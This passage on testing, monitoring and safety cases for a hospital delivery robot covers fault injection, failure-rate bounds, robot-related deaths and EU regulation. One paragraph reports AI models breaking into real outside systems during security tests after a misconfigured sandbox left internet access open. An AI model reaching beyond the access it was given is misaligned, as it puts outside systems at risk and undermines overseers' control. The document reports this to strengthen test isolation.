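Some commands must be carried out quickly but still need to be checked. Feng and colleagues suggest lightweight authentication, separate processing for safety-critical tasks, and scheduling that makes delays predictable. Engineers can account for a predictable delay when they calculate the stopping distance. If the check always takes less than 0.02 seconds, it adds at most a centimetre at the fetching robot's speed.

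Hardware limits can often satisfy both teams. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* calls for limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. A limiter on motor power, set at 0.6 metres per second, meets this requirement without delaying any messages. To keep the limiter independent, the hospital should make sure nobody can change its setting over the network, even though a technician will then have to visit every robot to adjust it.

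## Testing the whole system and watching it in use

The fetching robot's planner and drive unit each passed their makers' tests, but nobody tested the two together, so the unit error went unnoticed. The guards and fallbacks that engineers have since added could hide similar mismatches. Engineers therefore have to test the joined system, starting with tests that are cheap and can't hurt anyone. Some faults will still get through, so the hospital also has to keep watching the robot once it is in use.

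### Six kinds of test

| Test | For the fetching robot | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract test | Send the planner's real messages to the drive unit and measure the wheels | Both sides agree on this message | Effects of the other interfaces |
| Simulation | Run thousands of trips through a modelled hospital | Bad plans, unusual traffic | Anything missing from the model, such as a worn brake |
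| Real hardware, simulated surroundings | Lift the wheels off the floor and feed the computer artificial scans | Delays, overload, crashes | Grip, contact, people's reactions |
| Fault injection | Cut the lift's link in mid-ride | Whether the fallback works | Faults nobody thought of |
| Trial with people | Ask nurses new to the robot to use it in an empty ward | Misunderstandings | Habits that take months to form |
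| Limited release | Run one robot on one ward, with a technician nearby | Everyday surprises | Rare events, effects of a full fleet |

A contract test would expose the unit error within minutes, as long as the tester uses the planner's real output and measures the wheel speed. If each company writes a test from its own reading of the contract, both products will pass, because the planner company will confirm that "50" means half a metre per second and the drive unit's maker will confirm that anything above 2 is reduced to 2.

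Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which use real hardware in simulated surroundings, mainly reveal timing problems. For example, a planner that responds in 0.05 seconds on an engineer's workstation might take 0.3 seconds on the robot's own computer, three times the maximum data age in its contract with the drive unit.

Trials with people need enough newcomers to reveal misunderstandings. Suppose one nurse in ten thinks "pause" means "wait until I come back". A trial with five nurses has a 41% chance of including at least one who makes this mistake, and a trial with 20 has an 88% chance. Each nurse can be a newcomer only once, so every redesign of the screen needs new participants.

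Learned components need tests of their own. The National Academies explain that engineers can't formally verify large neural networks, so they have to rely on testing, including checks for accidental patterns the network has learned. They give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A hospital's person detector might similarly have learned to rely on blue uniforms, so its tests should include people in dressing gowns and winter coats.

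### What a simulator can predict

Engineers can simulate a year of deliveries without putting anyone at risk, but they have to choose what to simulate. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose basing that choice on the hazard analysis. In their example, a humanoid robot in a kindergarten must place cans at least 10 centimetres from a table's edge, so that a child who bumps the table doesn't knock one off. Engineers would build a digital copy of the classroom, vary the tables, can weights and lighting, and label each placement as safe or unsafe. For other hazards, they would program failures such as a blocked sensor into the scene. This is a sensible way to choose scenes, but the paper is a proposal and reports no trials.

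A robot can do well in simulation and badly in a real corridor. The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated training data and real conditions "sim-to-real shift". It also affects tests, since a simulator with only dry floors won't reveal that a robot can't stop on a wet one. The form of a test can matter too. Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise a Google DeepMind benchmark on which models judged physical dangers much worse from video than from text. When the models had to combine a robot's physical limits with visual cues, all of them broke the safety constraints at least 30% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but testers should still use camera images instead of written descriptions.

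Few published figures show how well simulated collision rates match real ones, and the closest evidence mostly concerns task success. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team described a simulator built on Veo, a video-generation model. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot-control model on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator accurately predicted the versions' relative performance, and the team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour.

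A correct ranking helps developers choose a version, but a hospital needs to know how often the robot will hit someone. Suppose a simulator predicts one collision per 1,000 trips for version A and two for version B, when the real figures are 10 and 20. The simulator ranks the versions correctly but underestimates both collision rates by a factor of ten.

The hospital can check its simulator against real trips by comparing events that are common enough to count. If 500 simulated trips include 10 hard stops and 500 real trips include 30, the simulator is leaving something out, perhaps people stepping out of side rooms. Agreement on hard stops would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the simulator represents collisions accurately.

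### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails on a proportion p of trips. The chance of n independent trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trips without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, but the approximation is rough when n is small. For the 12 trials in which the Siemens team interrupted a humanoid's communications, the approximation gives an upper bound of 25%, while the exact bound is 22%.

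The same formula works for hours. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes a serious accident less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours without one. Five robots each working 12 hours a day would take 137 years. If one accident happens along the way, the engineers need about 4.7 million hours instead. In practice, they would fix the cause, and the hours recorded with the old version would then be weaker evidence about the new one.

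The trials also have to resemble real use. If 2% of trips cross a wet floor, a test of 300 trips will include only about six wet ones. Six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on wet floors, even though the overall result suggests a rate below 1%. Engineers should calculate a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each dangerous condition and run extra trials where it is too high.

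### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection saves time because engineers don't have to wait for a rare fault. Suppose the lift's link fails once in 5,000 rides, and the danger is that the robot then gets out on the wrong floor. Engineers cut the link during 60 rides, and the robot behaves correctly every time. The chance of a wrong response to a link failure is then below 3/60, or 5%, so the chance of a wrong exit caused by a link failure is below

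0.05 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 100,000 rides.

Without fault injection, reaching the same bound would take 300,000 rides.

This saving depends on the estimate of one link failure in 5,000 rides being about right, and on the injected fault resembling a real one. Pulling out a cable stops every message, but a failing radio may deliver some messages, lose others and repeat a few. The engineers should therefore delay, duplicate and corrupt messages too. They can start in simulation, then repeat the worst cases on the real lift at night, keeping people away from it until the results are good.

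### Too many combinations to test

Faults can also occur together. Suppose engineers consider six of the robot's interfaces, each of which can be normal, late, wrong or silent. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take about 683 hours.

Pairwise testing reduces this by covering every pair of conditions at least once. Any two interfaces have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of conditions, and each test covers only one of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Six interfaces need slightly more than 16, and the smallest known set has 19 tests, which take just over three hours.

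The method can miss faults that need three conditions at once. The robot's trip to the wrong floor is one such fault, because it needs a robot in the lift, a lost link and a visitor pressing the call button on another floor. Three interfaces have 64 combinations of conditions, and 19 tests can cover at most 30% of them. Covering every set of three would take at least 64 tests. Engineers could test every set of three for the lift and only pairs elsewhere.

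Pairwise tests also do not cover order and timing. Losing the link before the doors close may be harmless, while losing it ten seconds later strands the robot. A single test of each pair will also usually miss a fault that appears only once in 50 attempts.

### Right once and right every time

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one successful test shows only that it can succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions.

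The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

These were single questions, not robot tasks. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so failure rates for ordinary requests are probably lower. The lesson about testing still applies to robots, because they repeat similar tasks all day. If a robot picks the right bottle 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of completing ten trips without a mistake.

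A tester should therefore word each request in several ways and repeat each wording. Twenty requests, each with four wordings tried four times, make 320 runs. The robot should pass a request only if all 16 of its runs are correct. The average success rate over all 320 runs could be high even if the robot always brought disinfectant when a nurse asked for "the white bottle".

### The test setup has interfaces too

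In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its AI models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

A robot's test bench can have the same problem. If an engineer copies the lift's network address from the live system, a simulated robot could call the real lift while a patient is using it. Before each test, someone should try to reach the real equipment from the bench and confirm that the attempt fails.

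The opposite problem is a test that can't detect the fault it was designed to find, like the Mars Polar Lander test with wrongly wired sensors. Engineers can check for this by planting a known fault, such as sending the drive unit a speed in the wrong units, and seeing whether the test reports it.

### People who enter the machine to fix it

Most of these tests cover a robot doing its normal job, but many robot-related deaths happen while workers are repairing or adjusting one. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study by the US workplace-safety research institute NIOSH, identified 41 deaths. The accounts of 24 of them mention maintenance. Of the 17 that describe the task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

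A death in March 2018 shows how this can happen without an obvious breakdown. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* cites one source, an accident record from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched the three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker entered one robot's area, and its arm came down and struck the worker's head.

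The operator had restarted the robots at the worker's request, and nothing in the account suggests that the robots departed from their programmed cycle. It is unclear from the account why the worker went in, whether a gate or sensor should have stopped the arm, or where this happened. A useful test for such a cell would be to push a dummy into each robot's area mid-cycle and check that the arm stops.

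In other deaths, a repair or a reset may have started the machine. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes a laser-guided vehicle that stopped in a warehouse in 2015 because something was in its path. Investigators believe a worker pulled plastic off its forks without pressing the emergency stop. With the obstruction gone, the vehicle resumed automatically, and the forks came down on him. Michigan State University describes a Michigan case in which a foreman was cleaning sensors and handling a connector when a robot arm moved and pushed him into a press. The gate had no interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate.

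An interlock isn't enough if someone else can restart the machine. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that in December 2024, sensors stopped a robot when an 18-year-old worker went in to clean a sensor. A coworker who didn't know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the 18-year-old was killed. In Alabama in 2016, a robot restarted and crushed a 20-year-old who had entered its station to clear a sensor fault. According to Claims Journal (2016), OSHA found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

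The usual protection is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and locks the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. The fetching robot needs something similar. Suppose it stops because of dust on its scanner, and when a technician wipes the scanner, the path looks clear and the robot drives over the technician's foot. To prevent this, removing a key should cut power to the motors until the technician puts it back. After any fault, the robot should also wait for a deliberate restart by someone who can see all round it.

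Testers can check this by removing the key, then cleaning, unplugging and reconnecting every sensor while another person presses "resume" on the ward's screen. The wheels and arm must stay still throughout. The position of the controls also matters. In Ohio, an automated vehicle ran over and injured a worker's hand when he reached under it for the safety switch.

### What the injury records leave out

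That Ohio case comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) instead used the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA.

| Study | Records | Cases | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layne | US work deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 stationary robots, 7 mobile; 24 deaths mention maintenance |
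| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | Severe injuries reported to OSHA, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 stationary robots, 23 mobile |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 85% needed only medical care or up to seven days off work |

The share of deaths involving maintenance in Layne's study is a lower bound, because some accounts are too short to include what the worker was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of those after, but better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

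The cases are hard to find because the injury codes had no separate category for robots, so researchers search the written accounts for words such as "robot" or "driverless". In Ohio, this produced 2,399 possible claims, of which only 1,076 involved robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker who died of natural causes. The search can also miss cases. Layne didn't search for "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot" and believes the study undercounts deaths. CDC has called for a standard way to classify robot injuries.

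The accounts also contain little about how the accidents happened. The Ohio claims describe each injury in one to three sentences. In 55% of the claims, reviewers couldn't determine whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't determine whether it had power. Accounts this short are unlikely to show that two machines used different units or that a worker misunderstood a display.

Counts also don't measure the risk per robot or per hour of work. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. US deaths stayed fairly steady, at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, but we can't tell from these records by how much.

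### Near misses and logs

A hospital with five robots will probably have too few injuries to learn from. Near misses are more common, so they can reveal a change sooner. The hospital needs a clear definition of a near miss, such as any hard stop with a person less than half a metre away. Suppose the robots average 12 near misses a month. If nothing has changed and the events are independent, a month with 24 or more should happen only about once in 700 months. If such a month comes just after an update, the update is the first thing to check.

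The robots can record hard stops automatically, but only people can report that they misunderstood a message or nearly tripped over a parked robot. Staff will report less if their reports usually lead to blame or retraining. A fall in reports may mean that the ward has become safer or that staff have stopped filling in the form. Comparing the reports with the automatic count can help distinguish the two. If reports halve while the number of hard stops stays steady, staff are probably reporting fewer of the problems they see.

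After an accident, investigators need to know what each side sent, received and displayed. In the unit error, the planner would log a request for 50, and the drive unit would log a request for 50 that it reduced to 2. Each entry looks reasonable alone, and investigators could see the mismatch only if both logs included the unit of measurement, or if a separate sensor recorded the true wheel speed.

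Each entry also needs the software version, the time one side sent the message and the time the other received it. The clocks have to agree to within a few hundredths of a second, or investigators may get the order of events wrong. When a person presses a button, the log should also record what was on the screen. If a nurse pressed "resume" while the screen still showed an old camera image, a log with only the button press would make the nurse look careless.

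Continuous video of patients would be intrusive, so the robot could keep only numerical data from routine trips and save video from the minute before and the minute after a hard stop, a fault or a press of the emergency button. It should copy these records to another computer immediately, since a collision or a restart could erase the originals.

### Changing a system already in use

Test results apply to the system that engineers tested, and hospitals change constantly. Under change control, someone reviews each change before it takes effect and decides which tests to repeat. The interface records make this easier. A new floor polish affects the braking distance, so engineers need to repeat the braking tests. They need to repeat the 320 runs when the language model changes, because a new version affects how the robot interprets requests. The supplier must therefore agree to give notice before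 replacing a cloud model.

Changing one part of a system can have effects far from that part. For example, a Waymo update to how its cars predicted other road users' movements led some of the cars to drive past stopped school buses. Engineers should therefore keep a set of old tests and run them after every update, including tests of functions that nobody meant to change.

Moving the robot to another building is also a change. The National Academies note that medical imaging systems often make more errors when they move from a university hospital to a hospital with different patients. A robot that has worked well on a surgical ward may have trouble on a children's ward because children are shorter than adults and run around more.

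The 3/n rule also helps to set the length of each stage in a staged update. If one robot makes 140 trips in a week and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2%. Five robots make 2,800 trips in four weeks, which lowers the bound to about 0.1% if none fails. Rarer faults will appear only after the full release, so the hospital must be able to return to the previous version quickly. Engineers should rehearse that return, because the old software may not be able to read maps or settings that the new version has saved.

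### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the robot

After an accident, managers may be tempted to treat it as a one-off, especially if the ward has come to depend on the robot. It is easier to agree on the limits beforehand. The hospital might choose these:

| Trigger | Who acts | What they withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot injures someone, or moves during maintenance | Nurse in charge or technician on site | That robot, with its logs saved |
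| Two robots have the same unexplained fault | Hospital engineer | Every robot with that software version |
| 24 or more near misses in a month | Safety manager | The latest update |
| Lift link fails twice in a day | Hospital engineer | Lift rides, but not trips on one floor |

The person who acts must be on duty and must not need a manager's permission. The hospital should return the robot to service only after it has identified a likely cause, made a change that addresses it, and repeated the tests that should have caught it. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital could restart with one robot under supervision, but a week without a recurrence would be weak evidence that the problem has gone.

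Withdrawing a robot can also delay urgent medicines. If the hospital has reduced its number of porters, staff may hesitate to stop a robot even when the rules require it. A planned day without robots every few months would show whether the remaining porters can manage.

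## Showing an assessor that the whole system is safe

After the tests, an assessor has to judge whether the fetching robot may go into service. The assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or the hospital itself, and can't repeat all the engineers' work. The engineers therefore present that work as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

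*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system explain how they have met it. This approach suits technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

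### What goes into the case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a system with many interfaces, it also helps to write down the assumptions and doubts separately.

A claim has to be specific enough that a test could contradict it, such as "the robot leaves the lift only on the requested floor" rather than "the robot is safe". Evidence might be a record of 60 rides in which engineers cut the lift's link. The argument is the reason that record supports the claim, for example that cutting a cable resembles a real radio failure. An assumption is something taken as given in the argument. A doubt is a reason the claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. Doubts are the easiest part to leave out, because the people writing the case usually want the assessor to accept it.

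### The robot in the lift

Here is a short case for the claim that the fetching robot can ride the service lift between floors 1 and 4 without injuring anyone or blocking the lift in an emergency. The test results are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot enters only an empty car | 200 trials with people, beds and trolleys in the way | Scanner is clean | Scanner may miss a low footplate |
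| Robot leaves only on the requested floor | 60 rides with the link cut; robot read the floor marker each time | Nobody moves the markers | A weak radio may fail differently from a cut cable |
| Robot clears the doorway in a fire alarm | 20 alarm drills | One metre of free floor outside | A crowd may fill that space |
| A porter can free a stuck robot within two minutes | Timed drills on day and night shifts | A porter with a lift key is on duty | Staff knew about the drills |

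The main claim holds only if all four rows do. If the assessor gives each row a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong lies between 5%, if all four would be wrong together, and 20%, if no two could be wrong at once. With twelve rows, the upper figure would be 60%, so a longer case needs stronger support for each row.

Suppose the hospital receives a separate case from each supplier. The robot maker assumes in its case that the lift has reached the right floor, but the lift maker guarantees this only while the link works. Both cases may be sound, but neither supports the second row of the table, so the robot can still get out on the wrong floor.

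The reasoning in the two cases can also be circular. The robot maker might argue that nobody will get caught between the robot and the doors because the doors reopen on contact. The lift maker might argue that the robot's scanner keeps it clear of closing doors, so nobody needs to test the doors against a 60-kilogram robot. Each case then relies on a safeguard that the other supplier hasn't tested for this purpose.

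An assessor can find both problems by checking the assumptions, as for any interface contract, and asking for the evidence behind each guarantee. Suppose the robot maker's case has 14 assumptions. If the lift maker guarantees eight and the hospital's conditions of use cover another five, there is one that nobody has covered, and it needs attention before the other 13.

### Joining ethics, system safety and AI

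The hospital's case also has to cover learned components and the people they affect. The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues set out in 2025, puts these subjects into one case. BIG stands for balanced (it weighs safety against other values), integrated (it links social claims to technical ones) and grounded (it builds on established safety engineering). *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) presents the argument to industry, with examples that include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots.

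The argument has four levels, each supporting the one above:

| Level | What the developer argues | Question for the fetching robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | People share the benefits and remaining risks fairly | Do visitors bear a risk and get nothing in return? |
| System | The system is safe inside and outside its intended conditions | What happens on a wet floor? |
| Purpose-built model | The model meets requirements that come from the system's hazards | Does the detector find people in wheelchairs? |
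| General-purpose model | The model can't cause unacceptable outcomes, or controls reduce the risk | Can the language model open the drug drawer? |

The University of York's *The BIG Argument* combines three existing methods: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for the system and AMLAS for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages: defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, then checking its data, training, test results and deployment. The framework's fourth level relies on newer proposals, which Habli and colleagues say still lacked independent scrutiny.

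A medical example shows how the levels connect. A program learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It recommended sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers traced this hazard to the training objective, added a penalty for large changes and gave the program information about the relative change in dose. Retraining reduced the figure to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so a safety case would have to show how the remaining sudden changes would be caught.

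Another example comes from a study of how intensive-care staff give infusions. The written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before starting, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to start and then write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would remove that flexibility. The fetching robot's rule that only a pharmacist can release controlled drugs needs checking for the same problem.

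The 2025 paper takes its examples from separate projects. A dressing robot illustrates the ethics level, a wildfire-detecting satellite illustrates the system level, and the sepsis program illustrates the model level. No single system goes through all four levels, and Habli and colleagues end by calling for case studies on actual AI systems. Researchers have tried parts of the framework, but the paper contains no evidence that a joined case would reveal more problems than separate ones.

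The framework can also lead users to overlook hazards between products, because it allows separate arguments for several systems and its diagram has no separate box for how those systems interact. A hospital that wrote one argument for the robot and another for the lift would still have the gap its suppliers left, with no argument covering how the two work together. It has to define the system as the robot, the lift and the staff together. A factory would have to include its vehicles' traffic manager, and a humanoid's safety case would have to include anyone close enough to be hit if it falls.

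### What the standards cover

Standards provide some of the argument ready-made, but they mostly stop at the edge of a product or an industry.

| Standard | What it asks for at a boundary | What it leaves to the integrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218 (2025), industrial robots | Maker supplies stopping data and limits of use; integrator assesses the whole application | Checking distances and contact in the real workplace |
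| IEC 61508 (2010 edition), functional safety | A dependability target for each safety function, and a safety manual for each compliant part | Finding hazards between the parts |
| ISO 21448 (2022), road vehicles | A search for hazards without faults, including foreseeable misuse | Choosing how much risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), autonomous products | A safety case that includes people and maintenance, with independent assessment | Choosing the design, tests and pass marks |
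| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), AI in functional safety | Nothing binding; it describes how to use AI in safety functions or guard it with other software | All of the requirements |

The successor project to the last of these, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to turn the description into requirements.

The failure-rate targets in IEC 61508 are useful but easy to misread, because they cover only hardware failures. A speed limiter at the standard's second level of integrity, working continuously, may have at most one dangerous hardware failure in a million hours. Five robots working 12 hours a day would take about 46 years to accumulate a million hours. The target doesn't cover a limiter that somebody has set to the wrong speed. For design mistakes, the standard prescribes careful development methods instead of a failure rate.

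None of these standards fits the fetching robot well. The industrial standard excludes healthcare robots, and ISO 21448 is for road vehicles. HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026) announces a project to write practical guidance on robots that work alongside people.

As with the contact limits, the hospital can still use the parts of the standard it can justify. ISO 21448's search for hazards that arise without a fault would suit the robot well, since the unit error and the wrong floor are both such hazards, though its traffic scenarios would be of little use.

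### Two laws for one lift ride

In the European Union, different laws will cover the AI in the robot and the AI in the lift. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the rules for machinery.

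*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply in full to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, so it may apply for about 18 months without those requirements.

Lifts stayed under the AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists them among the products whose AI safety components must meet the high-risk rules from 2 August 2028. A machine-learned person detector in the robot would therefore come under the Machinery Regulation, and a similar detector in the lift doors would come under the AI Act. An ordinary lift controller contains no AI, so neither set of AI requirements covers it, even though it strands the robot by returning the lift to passenger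 use.

The change should save robot makers some duplicate work. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the complete machine, including the integration of its AI component, should need only one conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. That assessment would cover the boundary between the planner and the wheels, but not the lift. EUROGIP adds that the effect in practice depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

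The move may drop a useful duty in Article 25 of the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment requires the Commission to carry over the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it doesn't list Article 25. A robot maker that wants details from its model supplier should therefore require them in the purchase contract.

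A legal mark of conformity will also prove less than a buyer might expect. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, embedding high-risk AI in a product doesn't automatically require an outside assessor. Where product law allows it, the maker can rely on harmonised standards, and products that follow them are presumed to meet the law. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lift-door detector sold in July 2028 could remain in use for years without meeting those rules.

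### Who answers for an interface

An interface has at least two sides, so each supplier can plausibly say that a problem there belongs to the other. The parties need to agree on a division before anything goes wrong:

| Party | Answers for | Must pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot maker and lift maker | Own product within its stated conditions | Assumptions, units, stopping distances, response to a lost link |
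| Model supplier | Model's behaviour in the conditions it tested | Version, test results for each condition, known weaknesses, notice of changes |
| Integrator | Behaviour of the joined system | Joint hazard analysis, conditions of use, remaining doubts |
| Operator | Keeping to the conditions of use | Near misses, workarounds and building changes, reported back to the others |

A hospital that is both operator and integrator is responsible for the wrong-floor hazard, whatever the makers' certificates cover. A maker that hid an assumption is still at fault, so the last column matters as much as the second.

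Much of that information never reaches the buyer. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, they conclude that opaque AI supply chains are a structural barrier to safety. Organisations that buy AI often can't find out where the training data came from or how much human work lies behind a supposedly automated system, so they can't assess the risk properly.

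Hidden human work is a safety problem for the fetching robot because it is also a hidden interface. If the maker quietly sends difficult images to people in another country for labelling, the robot's behaviour may depend on how many of those people are on shift. The review's literature search lasted 20 days and covered research papers, news reports and social media posts. The review is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often missing information leads to an accident.

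In their companion paper, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), Coldicutt and colleagues suggest that buyers use their purchasing power to demand this information. One hospital may have little influence over a large model supplier, but several buying together would have more. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British technology trade body techUK, also treats the purchase as a checkpoint and favours evidence that suppliers can reuse for many customers. Reuse would cut costs, but the evidence needs to include its assumptions, because braking tests on a dry factory floor don't show how well a robot will stop on a freshly mopped hospital floor.

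### How much should count as safety

The case for the lift ride covers physical injury and blocked exits. In *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, Martinetti and colleagues (2021) find that laws, like the robot standards, have traditionally treated safety as a physical matter. They want policymakers to also include social interaction, psychological effects, cybersecurity, changes over time and effects on society. The official definition of harm has already moved a little in this direction. Its drafters removed the word "physical" before "injury", partly so that it could include unreasonable psychological stress.

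The practical objection to a wider definition is that it is harder to test and enforce. A technician can measure a contact force in an afternoon and compare it with a limit, but stress builds up over months, and on a hospital ward it has many causes besides the robot. Martinetti and colleagues themselves note that designers have no common guidelines for psychological safeguards or for checking whether they are adequate. Without an agreed test, a careless maker can claim to meet a rule as easily as a careful one.

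This justifies choosing the wider claims carefully, but not leaving them all out. Stress can lead to physical injury, since a tired or nervous worker pays less attention near a moving arm. Some stress can also be measured. The same paper describes a questionnaire that grades work-related stress and takes account of technology, including robots. The hospital could give it to staff on the robot's ward and on a similar ward without one, before the launch and again six months later. A clear rise in stress on the robot's ward alone would count against the case.

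Coldicutt and colleagues draw the system's boundary even wider, to include the pay of data workers and the water that data centres use. These are serious concerns when a hospital decides what to buy, but an assessor looking at lift rides cannot settle them. Including them in the same verdict could also let a good environmental record obscure a dangerous door. They fit better in the BIG argument's ethics level.

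### When the authors convince themselves

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise, and they left more than 40% of the hazards open.

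Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe, as they would in a hazard analysis. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Organisations adopt them largely because the approach seems sensible.

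The usual remedy is to give somebody else the job of challenging the argument. This challenger shouldn't have helped to write the safety case, shouldn't lose money if the launch is late, and should be able to send objections straight to the assessor. For each claim, the challenger writes down what would make it false and looks for that. In the lift example, the challenger might ask what happens if a cleaner covers the floor marker with a poster, then cover the marker to find out.

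The hospital can test the challenger too by planting ten known flaws, such as a test record from the wrong software version, in a copy of the case. If the challenger finds seven of them along with 14 real flaws, there are probably about 14/0.7 = 20 real flaws in all. The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to spot than the real ones. A night nurse or a lift mechanic would probably find problems that a second robot engineer would miss.

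A safety case is still better than a set of certificates if someone seriously challenges it, because it puts the assumptions in writing, where the challenger can dispute them. Leveson's objection is hard to answer when there is no such challenger.

### Questions for the assessor

Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era*, from the industrial trade fair, suggests that buyers ask how a robot detects people, what happens when a sensor fails, and how the vendor records changes to its AI models. An assessor can go further and decide in advance which answers are unacceptable:

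| Question | Answer that should lead to refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Who answers for the robot and lift together? | "Each maker answers for its own product" |
| Who guarantees each assumption? | Nobody, for any assumption that safety depends on |
| What if a person gives a wrong answer, or none? | "Our staff are trained" |
| What if the sensor that detects people fails? | The only check uses the same sensor |
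| What if every robot loses its connection at once? | "That has never happened" |
| Which software and model versions did you test? | Different ones from those in use |
| Can a supplier change the model without notice? | "Yes" |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong? | Only the people who wrote it |
| What result would make you withdraw the robot? | "We would decide at the time" |

Some of these answers may come from a supplier that has done good work but described it badly. The assessor can let the supplier try again, but should ask for the evidence itself rather than a reworded answer.

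An assessor can also refuse only part of a proposal. If nobody can explain what happens when the link drops during a lift ride, the assessor can refuse lift rides but let the robot make deliveries on one floor while engineers fit the floor markers. This is safer than approving lift rides with a note that the problem needs further work. The Nimrod's safety case contained many such notes.
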